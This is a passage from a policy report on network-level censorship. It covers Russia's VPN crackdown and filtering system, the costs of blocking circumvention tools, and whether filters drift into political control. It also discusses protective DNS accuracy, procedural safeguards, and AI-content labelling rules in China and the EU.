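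The regulator's equipment can recognise many VPNs by their traffic patterns and addresses, but newer tools disguise their traffic as ordinary HTTPS. Kolomychenko reports that foreign VPNs built for privacy became unreliable, while developers, many of them Russian emigrants, produced new ones built to evade blocking.

The Russian government also banned VPN advertising in 2025 and in 2026 stopped people from topping up Apple accounts through their phone bills, a common way to pay for VPN apps. bne IntelliNews' *Russian authorities crack down on VPN use* (2026) reports that the digital ministry told large companies that from mid-April they must refuse visitors who use VPNs or lose tax breaks and other benefits. The ministry also asked mobile operators to charge customers who use more than 15 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month.

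These measures affect people who aren't evading blocks. Around a million employees of Russian companies worked remotely in 2025, and their employers normally rely on VPNs for security. A Russian security executive warned that the checks would turn away legitimate users and slow services down.

Natalya Kaspersky, co-founder of the security company Kaspersky Lab, warned that VPNs often use the same protocols as critical infrastructure. She also blamed Roskomnadzor for a large disruption at several banks on 3 April but later retracted that claim, so the outage is poor evidence of collateral damage. In July, Kolomychenko expected a war of attrition with no clear winner.

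### What it costs to block the tools

Tools for evading censorship usually pass traffic through machines in other countries. The harm a censor does by blocking those machines depends on who else uses the same networks. Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, measured this for Snowflake, which relays traffic through volunteers' computers and phones. They matched the networks where they found volunteers against a list of the million most popular websites.

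| Type of network | Share of volunteers' addresses | Share of popular sites lost if a censor blocked these networks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers, mostly serving homes | 83% | Under 10% |
| Hosting and cloud companies | 13% | Over 80% |

Overblocking rises sharply when the blocklist reaches the biggest cloud companies. Chen and colleagues added networks to the list one at a time, starting with those where volunteers appeared most often. Blocking the top 5% would cut off more than half of the volunteers' addresses and none of the 100 most popular sites. Later, adding Amazon's main network raised the share of those 100 sites affected from 1.4% to 5.5%, and adding Cloudflare's raised it from 8.2% to 17.8%.

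These figures count only websites. Blocking foreign home networks would also disrupt services that connect people directly, such as some calls and games, and Chen and colleagues did not measure that harm. Even so, the pattern matches Spain's football blocks, where blocking a few shared addresses caused nearly all the damage. A censor can block foreign home networks without losing many websites, but blocking the large cloud companies would cut off many. Propaganda sites can also use those companies to make themselves harder to block.

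### Websites made to be replaced

Publishers can also move to new sites, as RT and the football pirates did. AI makes this easier because it can quickly fill a new site with articles that don't match the old ones, so a filter can't find the replacement just by looking for copies.

Nobody appears to have measured how long AI-made propaganda sites stay at one address, so any estimate of how well blocking them works depends on assumptions. Suppose an operator leaves a domain once providers block it and needs some time to open another and attract readers there. The share of time that readers can reach the operation is:

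reachable share = time to block a new domain ÷ (time to block a new domain + time to replace it)

| Time to block a new domain | Operator needs a week to replace it | Operator needs a day | Operator needs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.3% | 2% | 33% |
| 1 day | 13% | 50% | 96% |
| 1 week | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 months | 93% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Italy's deadline for blocking pirate streams is 30 minutes, counted only from when a rightsholder reports the stream. China took about three months to block ccpcoronavirus.com. Most EU countries still weren't blocking Sputnik's new domain five months after it moved. With delays of months, even an operator who needed a week to open each new site would remain reachable most of the time.

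Finding AI content farms quickly and giving their owners a fair hearing would probably take longer than judging the sites. NewsGuard was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month in early 2026. If checking each one took an hour, two to four full-time reviewers could keep up. Ten times as many sites would need 20 to 35 reviewers, which a national regulator could still afford.

The calculation also understates how hard it is for publishers to get round blocks. A new domain has no regular readers, and the small obstacles that put off VKontakte users would put off some readers of a site that keeps moving. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25 when Pornhub blocked whole states. Caesmann and colleagues found that alternative suppliers did not fill the gap after the EU banned RT and Sputnik. AI can produce as many sites as an operator wants, but the operator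 still has to attract readers to each one. This matters less to an operation that relies on strangers clicking links in social media posts, because it can post new links.

Once the operator has moved to a new domain, the block on the old one only stops people who follow old links. If those visits halve every day, 90% of them come within about three days. If they halve every week, that takes a little over three weeks. After that, the block does almost no good, but it can harm whoever registers the name next.

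A regulator that added 400 such domains a month and never removed any would have 4,800 on its list after a year. About 1% to 6% of them would still be worth blocking.

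## Do blocking systems slide into political control?

A blocklist can expand to cover new kinds of material as well as more addresses. Opponents of network filtering often warn that a state will build a filter for a narrow purpose and later turn it against lawful political speech. But a filter can expand beyond its original target without being used against political speech, so a case of expansion is only partial evidence for the warning.

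Alternatively, governments that already want to censor may be the ones that build filters, giving child protection as their public reason. If so, a government that doesn't want to censor could run a filter safely.

If the filter itself causes the slide into political control, political blocking should also appear in countries where nobody planned it. If the government's intentions cause it, countries with similar equipment should use it differently, and governments that want to censor should try to block political speech even before they have good tools.

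### Russia's path to its 2026 system

In November 2012, under a law on protecting children from harmful information, Russia opened a national register of websites that internet providers had to block. The register covers pornography, drugs and "extremist" material, according to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic*.

Russia used its blocking system for political purposes within 16 months of launching it. A law in force from February 2014 let prosecutors order blocks over calls for riots or unauthorised protests, without going to court. In March 2014 providers blocked the opposition news sites Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that these blocks violated freedom of expression. It also ruled for Vladimir Kharitonov, whose site about electronic publishing was blocked because it shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed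 folk tales.

The Russian government had shown that it wanted to censor well before 2012, which weakens the case that this was a slide into political control. ACF's *Access Denied* (2026), a history by the foundation the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny started, describes the register as one stage in a campaign that began with national television. Critics also saw the danger in advance, and Russian-language Wikipedia closed for a day in July 2012 to protest against the bill.

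The Russian government tried and failed to block Telegram in 2018. A "sovereign internet" law followed in 2019. Its stated aim was to keep the Russian internet running if foreign countries cut it off, but it also required providers to install state-supplied equipment for deep packet inspection, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU. Providers had carried out the earlier blocks themselves. Only the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls the new equipment, according to *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) by Mediazona, an independent Russian news outlet. The mass rollout ran from 2020 to 2023.

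Roskomnadzor soon used Russia's filtering boxes against political targets. It slowed Twitter in March 2021. That September, an app from the Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF) was recommending the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. Roskomnadzor blocked the domains the app used, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores under government pressure just before the election. This account comes from ACF, a party to the dispute, but the removals were widely reported at the time.

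On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Roskomnadzor announced that news media could use only information from official Russian sources. A week later it began blocking the BBC, Deutsche Welle, Meduza and others for "spreading false information", as OONI's *Censorship Chronicles* recounts. The same day, Russia adopted prison terms of up to 15 years for false information about the army. Accurate reports now counted as false if they contradicted official statements.

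By early 2023 OONI had confirmed blocks on 139 news domains, and in the year to September 2024 it confirmed 279. Some of the increase came from testing more sites, because OONI's partner added 196 news addresses to the test list in March 2024. Some came from Russia's retaliation after the EU banned four more Russia-linked outlets. Russia announced restrictions on 81 European outlets, and OONI's tests show those blocks starting in August 2024.

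Overblocking continued even with better equipment. ACF reports that in November 2024 the equipment began dropping connections to Cloudflare that used encrypted SNI, and thousands of websites became unreachable from Russia.

From August 2025 Russia's regulator blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, officially to fight phone fraud, and then slowed both services. By late March 2026 only about one in four attempts to open Telegram succeeded, according to Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*. The block was meant to strengthen political control, but pro-government channels lost a larger share of their views than opposition channels did. A Novaya Gazeta count cited in the same analysis found that pro-government channels lost 40% of their Telegram views in the second half of March, while opposition channels, whose readers were more used to VPNs, lost 17%.

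The broadest measure is the allowlist. Russia has repeatedly shut down mobile internet since 2025, citing Ukrainian drones. In September 2025 it introduced a list of 57 websites that would keep working during shutdowns, including government services, banks, a state news agency and the state-backed messenger Max. A list that short blocks almost every harmless site, including most Russian ones. In March 2026 mobile internet in central Moscow was out for nearly three weeks.

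A place on the allowlist quickly became something the state could withhold. Mediazona cites a report that the security service, the FSB, asked several large banks to install its interception equipment, and that those that didn't comply lost their places. In August 2026 the digital ministry began acting against allowlisted sites that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). The ministry also told hosting companies and CDNs to move allowlisted sites to separate ranges of addresses, a plan the FSB had approved, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Separate ranges would let the state block the rest of the internet by address without accidentally cutting off approved sites.

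Most recently, Roskomnadzor built a machine-learning filter for 2.27 billion rubles and connected it to the inspection system, Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reports. Official documents disclose only that it runs a Russian-made model on the agency's own machines. Leonid Konik, a telecoms analyst quoted by www1.ru, expects the filter to block content by words and phrases and to find people who copied or quoted that content. Most pages are encrypted, so this would work only on material found by crawling the web, or if Russia intercepted TLS.

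Russia may have a way to intercept web traffic. After Western companies stopped certifying many Russian websites in 2022, the state set up its own certificate authority. Re: Russia notes that the authority's certificates work properly only in Russian browsers and argues that they let the regulator read traffic that users believe is private. Having such an authority doesn't establish that Russia is intercepting traffic on a large scale.

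Spending has risen with the ambitions.

| Period | Planned rubles | Rubles a year | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 24.7 billion | 8.2 billion | The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, cited by the opposition group ACF |
| Five years, announced in 2024 | almost 60 billion | about 12 billion | Reuters, cited by ACF |
| The three years from 2027 | almost 60 billion | about 20 billion | Draft state budget, reported by Forbes Russia |

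The table doesn't adjust for inflation, and the three plans may not cover exactly the same work. Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026) gives the last figure and says the reason for the increase is unclear. Even 20 billion rubles a year is only about 140 rubles per resident.

Part of the money pays for keeping up with traffic. The boxes could handle 382 terabits per second in 2025, and the ministry plans to raise that to 954 by 2030. When they are overloaded, they let traffic through unchecked, so blocked services briefly work again.

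Russia at first fits the rival explanation, because its government tried to block opposition sites and Telegram before it had good tools. But the equipment still mattered, since the same government that failed to block Telegram in 2018 could make it unreliable for most people in 2026.

### Filters in democracies

In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity funded by the internet industry, keeps a list of web addresses that show child sexual abuse. In 2004 the provider BT built Cleanfeed to block them. Cleanfeed first picked out traffic to suspect IP addresses, then compared the requested page with the list. On the unencrypted web of the time, this let it block one page without blocking the rest of the site.

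In 2011, at the request of Hollywood studios, the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that indexed pirated films. Courts then ordered blocks on The Pirate Bay in 2012 and, from 2014, on sites selling counterfeit watches and jewellery. Within seven years the technology was being used beyond its original purpose, although no minister had planned this.

After more than 20 years, however, the foundation's list still covers only child sexual abuse material. Each new purpose needed its own legal basis and a judge's order, and its targets went on a separate list. Britain's experience is evidence that filtering equipment attracts new uses, but those uses were commercial. Italy's Piracy Shield has similarly expanded from live sport to films and series.

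A narrow list can still contain mistakes. In December 2008 the foundation listed a Wikipedia page that showed a 1976 album cover with a naked girl on it. Several providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a handful of filtering machines, so huge numbers of British readers reached the site from the same few addresses. Wikipedia's defences against vandalism then stopped many of them from editing. The foundation removed the page from its list within days.

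Finland comes closer to political control. Its police began giving internet providers a secret list of foreign child abuse sites to block, and in 2008 they added lapsiporno.info, run by the Finnish activist Matti Nikki. Nikki's site criticised the filter and published many of the blocked addresses, arguing that most of them contained no child abuse. The police objected that the site linked to illegal material, and Finland's Supreme Administrative Court upheld the block in 2013. Whether or not the court was right, a country with a free press and independent judges had used a child abuse filter to block a site that criticised the filter.

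Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Slovakia's parliament gave the National Security Authority a temporary power to block harmful websites. The authority used it on Hlavné správy and a few other pro-Russian sites, and the power expired the same year. Robert Fico, who became prime minister again in October 2023, soon stopped dealing with several news outlets critical of him. His government would have inherited the blocking power if it had been permanent.

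The EU's list of banned Russian outlets has also grown since 2022, but the Council has added only outlets that it links to Russia's war. The ban has been in force for less than five years, which is a short test of whether it will slide into political control.

### Comparisons across countries

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts whether a government could block websites if it decided to and, separately, how often it blocks political information. Their answers help show how often filters become political tools, which a few cases can't establish.

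Many established democracies score highly on their ability to block sites but almost never block political material. Capacity alone therefore does not lead to political filtering, which supports the rival explanation. But we can learn little from this comparison about a democracy that later elects an authoritarian government. A better test would be to follow countries whose democracies weakened and check whether those that already had filters began political blocking sooner than those without. The scores are also partly circular, since experts may infer that a government can block sites from having seen it do so.

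*Terrorism and Internet Censorship*, a 2020 article by the political scientists Steven Meserve and Daniel Pemstein, found that a rise in terrorism predicted a rise in online censorship in democracies. It measured censorship by combining expert ratings with technology companies' reports of government removal requests. The measure includes removals by platforms as well as network blocks, and much of the removed material was probably terrorist propaganda, so it isn't a count of political abuse. Still, the finding suggests that governments widen their blocklists after frightening events.

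Laws against "fake news" supply the definition that a filter for falsehoods would enforce. *Chilling Legislation*, a 2023 study by Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw, found that 78 countries had passed or amended laws against false information by 2022, many of them with vague definitions and harsh penalties. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, counted 274 journalists in prison in December 2020, and 34 of them (12%) faced "false news" charges. Some of these governments would have jailed the same people under another law, so the figure doesn't measure how many were imprisoned only because of these laws.

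Malaysia is a partial test, because power changed hands. Its Anti-Fake News Act of April 2018 covered news that was "wholly or partly false". Within a month, police were investigating the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, for saying that someone had sabotaged a plane he was due to take. Mahathir won the election that May, and parliament repealed the act in late 2019.

Singapore's 2019 falsehoods law lets ministers declare a statement false and order a correction, with an appeal to the courts afterwards. The first orders went to critics of the government, including an opposition party. In 2023 the government used the law to make internet providers block two entire sites, each over one disputed article, because the sites had not complied with correction orders. The sites were Asia Sentinel, which covers regional news, and East Asia Forum, an academic site run from the Australian National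 University.

### The AI-fakes category in China and India

China already punishes people for AI-made falsehoods. On 24 November 2026 its Ministry of Public Security published ten cases from the year. *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes six of them. One person made a video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing and tourists fleeing, another faked a production line for toxic rice, and a third invented a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan. The other three involved a man posing as a police officer, fake posts in an entertainer's name, and the use of a public figure's likeness to sell goods.

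Two of the six people face criminal measures and four received administrative penalties. None of the six cases concerned criticism of the government, and the bridge video would probably count as a harmful falsehood almost anywhere. But the police chose which cases to publicise, so the list is weak evidence of how they use the category in general. They punished the authors, and the account gives no sign that the network identified or stopped the material.

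Chinese police have treated true statements as "rumours". The doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness that turned out to be Covid-19, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded him for making false statements. They withdrew the reprimand that March, after he had died of the disease.

In India the category has appeared in a political dispute. APC's *From the internet to the streets* explains that the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement, began in May 2026 after the chief justice compared some unemployed young people to cockroaches. The movement called a protest in Delhi for 10 October to demand the chief election commissioner's resignation over the alleged removal of 130 million people from the electoral rolls.

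Two days earlier, the IT ministry had sent large social media companies an advisory about protest-related information that was "false, misleading, manipulated or presented out of context", according to Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026). The advisory asked platforms to prioritise complaints from authorised government bodies, including the police, and to label AI-made content, especially content that purported to show current events.

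The advisory was not a blocking order and didn't involve internet providers. Hindustan Times' summary of it, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026), says that platforms must act within existing law. Labelling AI-made footage is also much milder than removing it. But the police, who were detaining protesters, were among the bodies that could complain about posts on the protest. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks Meta to review content recommendation system* (2026) reports that, a week after the advisory, the ministry asked Meta to make sure its recommendations didn't show users only a limited set of narratives. That request concerned which posts people saw, whether true or false.

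Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. A film critic's satirical post about a political party disappeared from X in India within hours, after a request from the IT ministry.

The government says that most takedowns of the past two years targeted fraud, child abuse and offences against women. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by SFLC.in, a legal group that records takedowns, documents restrictions on political posts around the October protest. The group also analysed removals after the spring protests and found that most were political. Both accounts could be right, since automated removal of scam advertisements could account for most of the 5.44 million, while the cases that reach a free-speech group come mainly from people who posted about politics. Neither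 side has published a random sample of the removed items.

Courts have provided only a limited check. In July the Delhi High Court ordered the government to unblock the party's X account, which had been offline for more than a month (Geo News, *Indian court orders govt to unblock 'Cockroach' party's X account*, 2026). The government's lawyer did not object (Jha, *Delhi High Court orders unblocking of Cockroach Janta Party's X Account*). About two weeks later, Meta withheld the party's Instagram account in India after a legal request (Shrivastav, *Cockroach Janta Party's Instagram Account Withheld In India Following Legal Request*).

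### Why filters widen

Adding a target to a working filter costs very little. BT told the High Court in 2011 that blocking Newzbin2 would cost about £5,000 to set up and £100 for each later update. In Russia, an official said in January 2026 that the boxes block an average of 5,500 more addresses and domains a day. That rate would add two million a year, but the same official gave a total of just over a million, so either the pace is recent or many blocks don't last.

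Low cost explains why blocking expanded in both Britain and Russia, but not why Britain's filter was extended to pirated films and Russia's to newspapers. Charging whoever requests a block may slow the growth, and Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that trademark owners must pay for the blocks they request. But such a charge wouldn't deter a government that already pays for its own blocking equipment.

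Secrecy is less closely linked to political use than critics often suppose. Re: Russia reports that blocks made by the inspection boxes appear in no public register, so publishers have nothing to challenge. But the Internet Watch Foundation also keeps its list secret, because publishing it would give people a directory of child abuse images, and that list has stayed narrow. In Finland, Nikki could contest the block only because site owners can usually tell when their own domain is on the list. Secrecy makes abuse harder to find and correct, so it matters most where nobody independent can inspect the list.

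Russia penalises providers for blocking too little, but no comparable penalty seems to apply to those that block a harmless site, so providers have a reason to overblock. From 2015, they had to host sensors that tested whether banned sites still opened, and ACF reports that the system issued fines automatically. In 2026, courts in Moscow and St Petersburg fined providers whose customers could reach blocked sites, usually YouTube, because traffic was bypassing the filtering boxes, and every recorded verdict was guilty.

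That imbalance produces overblocking in democracies too, as when Dutch providers adopted an unchecked blocklist that included Weibo. It doesn't make governments target political speech, but it gives a provider that might have ignored an order against a newspaper a financial reason to obey. Platforms in India face similar pressure, since they can lose their legal protection for what users post if they ignore a valid removal order.

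A vague definition of falsehood is the mechanism most closely tied to political use. Child abuse images have a fairly clear legal definition, and Britain's list stayed within it. Russia's 2022 law made the army's own statements the test of what was false, Malaysia's law covered partly false news, and India's advisory includes true material presented out of context. Each of these definitions was broad enough to cover the government's critics. The rival explanation applies here as well, because a government that wants to silence critics has reason to write a vague law.

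"AI-generated" is a more precise term than "falsehood", and a law that required content to be both would exclude any article a journalist wrote without AI. That limit holds only while officials respect it. India's advisory considered AI origin only for labelling, and its broader request covered false or misleading protest posts whether or not they were made with AI.

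## Could a narrower design keep overblocking low?

A government that wanted to avoid these problems could propose a much narrower filter than one for every falsehood. The most modest version would cover only a short list of domains that exist to deceive, such as copies of real newspapers under lookalike names. Staff would check each entry, and internet providers would block the domains by returning false DNS answers. Other versions add legal safeguards, replace the block with a warning, move the decision to the platform or the reader's device, or let through only approved sites.

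### A short list that people have checked

The closest working model is protective DNS, in which a resolver does not return the addresses of domains that spread malicious software or steal passwords. Companies, schools and public bodies sign up for it as a security measure. One such service in Britain handled 810 billion lookups in 2022 and blocked 11 billion of them (1.4%) across 420,000 domains, according to *Considerations for Protective DNS Server* (2026), a draft technical document.

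Operators build their lists from analysts' own findings, feeds from other security companies, and software that scores domains by how the name is spelled, who registered it, how its address changes and what its pages contain.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, studied 123,491 blocks that customers of a large security vendor reported as mistakes between 2019 and 2024. The vendor's list feeds the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. Its researchers agreed with the customers in 98% of cases. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses that had since cleaned up after a hack, so the original blocks had been correct.

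Complaints miss errors that nobody notices, so the researchers also built a program that searches the web for trustworthy evidence that a blocked domain is legitimate. Among 15 million domains that the vendor detected in two months, the program found 4,338 that the vendor then agreed were mistakes, or about one in 3,500. The real number must be higher, because the program found only 69% of known errors in an earlier test. But even if there were ten times as many mistakes as the program found, 99.7% of the blocks would be correct.

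Specialists still disagree about what belongs on such lists. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free threat lists with a week of lookups on an American research and education network. Users had looked up 1.79 million different names, of which 3,140 were on at least one list. Only 30 were on two lists, and none was on all three. The small overlap doesn't mean the lists are wrong, because their makers look for different threats. But the lists rarely give a reason for an entry, so outsiders can't easily spot mistakes.

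Wrong entries can also last for months. Half of the complaints that Liu and colleagues studied arrived more than 120 days after the vendor detected the domain. In *Filtering policy*, a message to a mailing list for DNS operators, Richards (2024) explains that the British company Nominet finds its mistakes when customers complain or analysts notice a warning sign, such as many different users requesting the same blocked name. Control D, another provider, lets its customers make an exception to a block immediately.

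Fraud is easier to identify than a false claim because an analyst can observe what a fraudulent site does. The analyst can load the page, see that it asks for a bank password, and ask the bank whether it owns the domain. If a page claims that a minister took a bribe, the page may contain no evidence either way, and the best evidence may be secret. The page's author may also argue in court that the claim is true, which a fraudster is unlikely to do.

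A list of deceptive news sites could be almost this reliable if it included sites only for faking their identity. Le Monde can easily confirm whether a site is impersonating it. Checking whether a local newspaper exists, as would be needed for Storm-1516's imitation papers, is harder but possible, since an analyst can look for staff, an office and a company registration. Listing sites for publishing falsehoods would bring back all the difficulties of judging claims.

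The identity rule would probably cause little overblocking. If reviewers listed the 358 sites that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516 and were wrong about one in a hundred, they would block three or four harmless sites. Readers would also lose little if a fake newspaper's accurate articles were blocked, since most of them are probably copies or rewrites of reports available elsewhere.

The list would also do little against most AI-generated falsehoods. It couldn't block a single post on a large platform, and it would cover fake newspapers whether AI or people wrote them. Readers could avoid the block by changing their DNS resolver, and site operators could keep moving to new domains.

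A rule about identity leaves less room for abuse than a rule about truth, but it still leaves some. A parody of a ministry's website also imitates a real institution, and the ministry would have a reason to call it deceptive. Protective DNS customers can switch providers if they dislike what theirs blocks. If every provider in a country had to apply the list to everyone, that would be full network-level filtering, and readers could not avoid it by switching.

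### Safeguards in the procedure

The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 forbids internet providers to block particular content, except in cases such as complying with a law or court order. Any such law must be proportionate and provide due process. In UPC Telekabel, a 2014 case about a film piracy site, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a block must be strictly targeted and must not needlessly deprive people of lawful material. Internet users must also be able to challenge the block in court. The court accepted that a block could be imperfect if it seriously discouraged people from reaching the illegal material.

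These principles did not prevent the damage in Spain and Italy, so a careful law would need more specific rules. One rule would ban blocking shared addresses, which the EU intellectual property office's 2023 paper on live piracy also advised against. In Spain, 107 addresses accounted for about 98% of the affected domains, and software could have recognised many of them as shared before the block began. eco, a German internet industry association, reports that Austria has banned address blocking altogether because of the risk of overblocking.

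The same 2023 paper compares acting through the hosting company, the domain and the IP address. According to the law firm Wiggin, it found removal by the host effective when the host cooperates and can act almost instantly, but less so against sophisticated pirates. Piracy Monitor's *EUIPO discussion paper* describes how pirates prepare mirror sites and spare servers so they can recover at once. A government could ask the host of a deceptive site to remove it, and block the domain only if the host refuses. It would have to accept that some sites would stay up, since it could not block a site on a CDN if readers used encrypted DNS and encrypted SNI.

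Automatic expiry would make blocking only slightly less effective. Suppose visits to a blocked domain halve every week because its operator has moved on. A 30-day block would then stop about 95% of the visits that a permanent block would. If a regulator added 400 domains a month, its list would hold about 400 at the end of a year instead of 4,800. Staff could recheck sites and renew the block on any that were still active and deceptive.

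Expiry would also correct mistakes before anyone reported them. Only about 23% of the complaints that Liu and colleagues studied came within 30 days of detection, so a 30-day limit would have ended most of those blocks before the customer complained. Disruptive Competition Project's *Italy's Piracy Shield* criticizes Italy's system for starting without an expiry date or a proper way to appeal.

Publishing the list lets outsiders find errors, as Van der Sar did with Weibo. It also gives the listed sites some publicity, though the block still stops readers who find an address there. Publication alone doesn't tell a site owner or reader that a particular failure is deliberate. Plonka and colleagues cite ICANN's May 2025 recommendation that resolvers return an error code identifying a deliberate block. Without such a code, most owners of wrongly blocked sites won't know they have anything to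 appeal.

An appeal also has to be quick enough for the kind of site involved. Italy's five-day limit may be tolerable for a small shop, but a newspaper blocked for that long in the last week of an election campaign would lose most of its remaining time to reach voters.

Liability for wrongful blocks would give whoever requests them a reason to check first. Suppose Spanish law had required LaLiga to pay €100 to each harmless site for every match day on which it was blocked. If nearly all of the 478,052 domains affected in Telefónica's worst hour were harmless, LaLiga would have owed about €48 million for that day alone. LaLiga says piracy costs clubs and the wider sports industry €600–700 million a year, so excluding shared addresses would soon have been worthwhile. Providers that obeyed a blocking order would need protection from such claims, because otherwise they could face penalties whether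 or not they blocked the site.

All of these safeguards reduce mistakes by a government that wants to avoid them. They are much weaker against one that wants to silence critics, because it can change the law, as Russia did to let prosecutors order blocks without a court, or appoint the people who hear the appeals. The safeguards also don't make the block harder to evade, and expiry and appeals make evasion a little easier for a determined operator.

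### A warning that the reader can pass

If the filter showed a warning that readers could dismiss, each mistake would do less harm. Chrome, Firefox and Safari already do this for fraud. Before opening a site on Google's Safe Browsing list, they show a full-page warning, which the reader can usually dismiss. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and password theft, and about a tenth of Firefox's.

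Warnings about false information can also change what people do. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2021), Ben Kaiser, Jerry Wei and colleagues tested two kinds of warning in a simulated search task. Participants routinely ignored a label beside the text, but a full-page warning led many to look for another source. The effect didn't depend on how well they understood the warning or how much harm they feared, so the interruption itself may have been enough.

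If so, a wrong warning will also turn people away from accurate pages. The earlier example filter, with a 1% false positive rate, wrongly flagged 9.99 million items a day and correctly flagged 950,000. If three-quarters of readers turned back at any warning, they would miss about 7.5 million accurate items and 710,000 falsehoods a day. Because 9% of the warnings would be correct, readers would probably soon learn to ignore them. A warning page therefore needs a short and accurate list almost as much as a block does.

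Internet providers also have no good way to show a warning page. They can use a false DNS answer to send the reader to their own server, but that server has no valid certificate for the site the reader wanted. On an HTTPS site, the browser displays a security alert instead, and many sites use a setting that stops the reader from clicking past it. So a network-level warning page works properly only on unencrypted sites or where the provider can intercept TLS. A browser can show a warning on any site, but then the filtering no longer happens in the network.

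A government that controlled the warning list could still use it to discredit a critical newspaper, but readers could open the paper and would know that somebody had intervened.

### Labels on platforms

Platforms can read each post, so they can act on a false one and leave alone a post that corrects it. China and the EU now require labels on some AI-made material, which gives platforms a milder option than removal.

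| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for the marking duty on older AI systems |
| Company offering the AI tool | Hidden label in every file, plus a visible label where the material could confuse the public | Machine-readable mark on most output, with exceptions such as spelling correction |
| Person publishing the material | Must declare that it is AI-made | Professional users must disclose deepfakes, and text on public matters that no editor or expert has reviewed |
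| Platform | Must check for AI material and label it | No labelling duty under the AI Act, though the Digital Services Act lists labels among the measures that very large platforms can take |

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out three levels of certainty for platforms' labels. If a file contains a hidden label, the platform tells readers that the material is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user has declared the material AI-generated, the platform tells readers that it might be. If there is neither but the platform detects signs of AI, it tells readers that the material is suspected to be AI-generated. A weak detection result therefore leads to a weaker label, whereas a network block can't be weakened in this way.

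Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the makers and professional users of AI systems. It defines deepfakes as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Satirical and artistic works need only a discreet disclosure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

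Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a person who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media does not have to disclose that it is a deepfake, and neither do platforms that only pass on other people's material. The tool's maker must still add the hidden mark, but if the user strips it out, there may be no one left with a duty to tell viewers.

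Both systems label material by how it was made, not by whether it is true, so readers must judge its truth for themselves. An accurate AI-made reconstruction of a real accident may need a label, but a lie that a person typed does not.

China has enforced its labelling rules vigorously, but nobody knows how much material still escapes. In February 2026 regulators announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). In March the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that six large platforms had removed over 37,000 videos and suspended more than 3,400 accounts (MLex, *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown*, 2026). In April it penalised people responsible for three ByteDance services that had not properly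 implemented the rules (Reuters, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, 2026).

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) puts the country's video uploads at more than 130 million a day. At that rate, the 37,000 removed videos are about one in 100,000 of a month's uploads. That share could be impressive or very poor, depending on whether almost everything else was correctly labelled. The rules set no detection rate for platforms to meet, and OCPL's author still found many unlabelled AI videos on WeChat and Rednote in June.

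OCPL also describes how people avoid the labels. One ByteDance image service gives paying users pictures without a visible mark, which the rules allow if the user accepts responsibility for labelling. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove marks, and taking a screenshot removes the hidden label. Platforms have also wrongly labelled human work as AI-generated. Writers who follow popular templates complain about this, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to show that they don't use AI.

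Western platforms often fail to label AI-generated content, even in easy cases. In early 2026 the publication Indicator uploaded more than 200 images and videos it had made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

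Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a larger audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September, just after the EU rules took effect. The platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI marks, and commonly removed those marks after upload. The researchers also examined 400 posts found through keywords on sensitive subjects such as elections and health. Of the 43 deepfakes they identified, 14 (33%) had a platform label, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The median view count for all deepfakes in the study, including some found through AI-related keywords, was 160,000.

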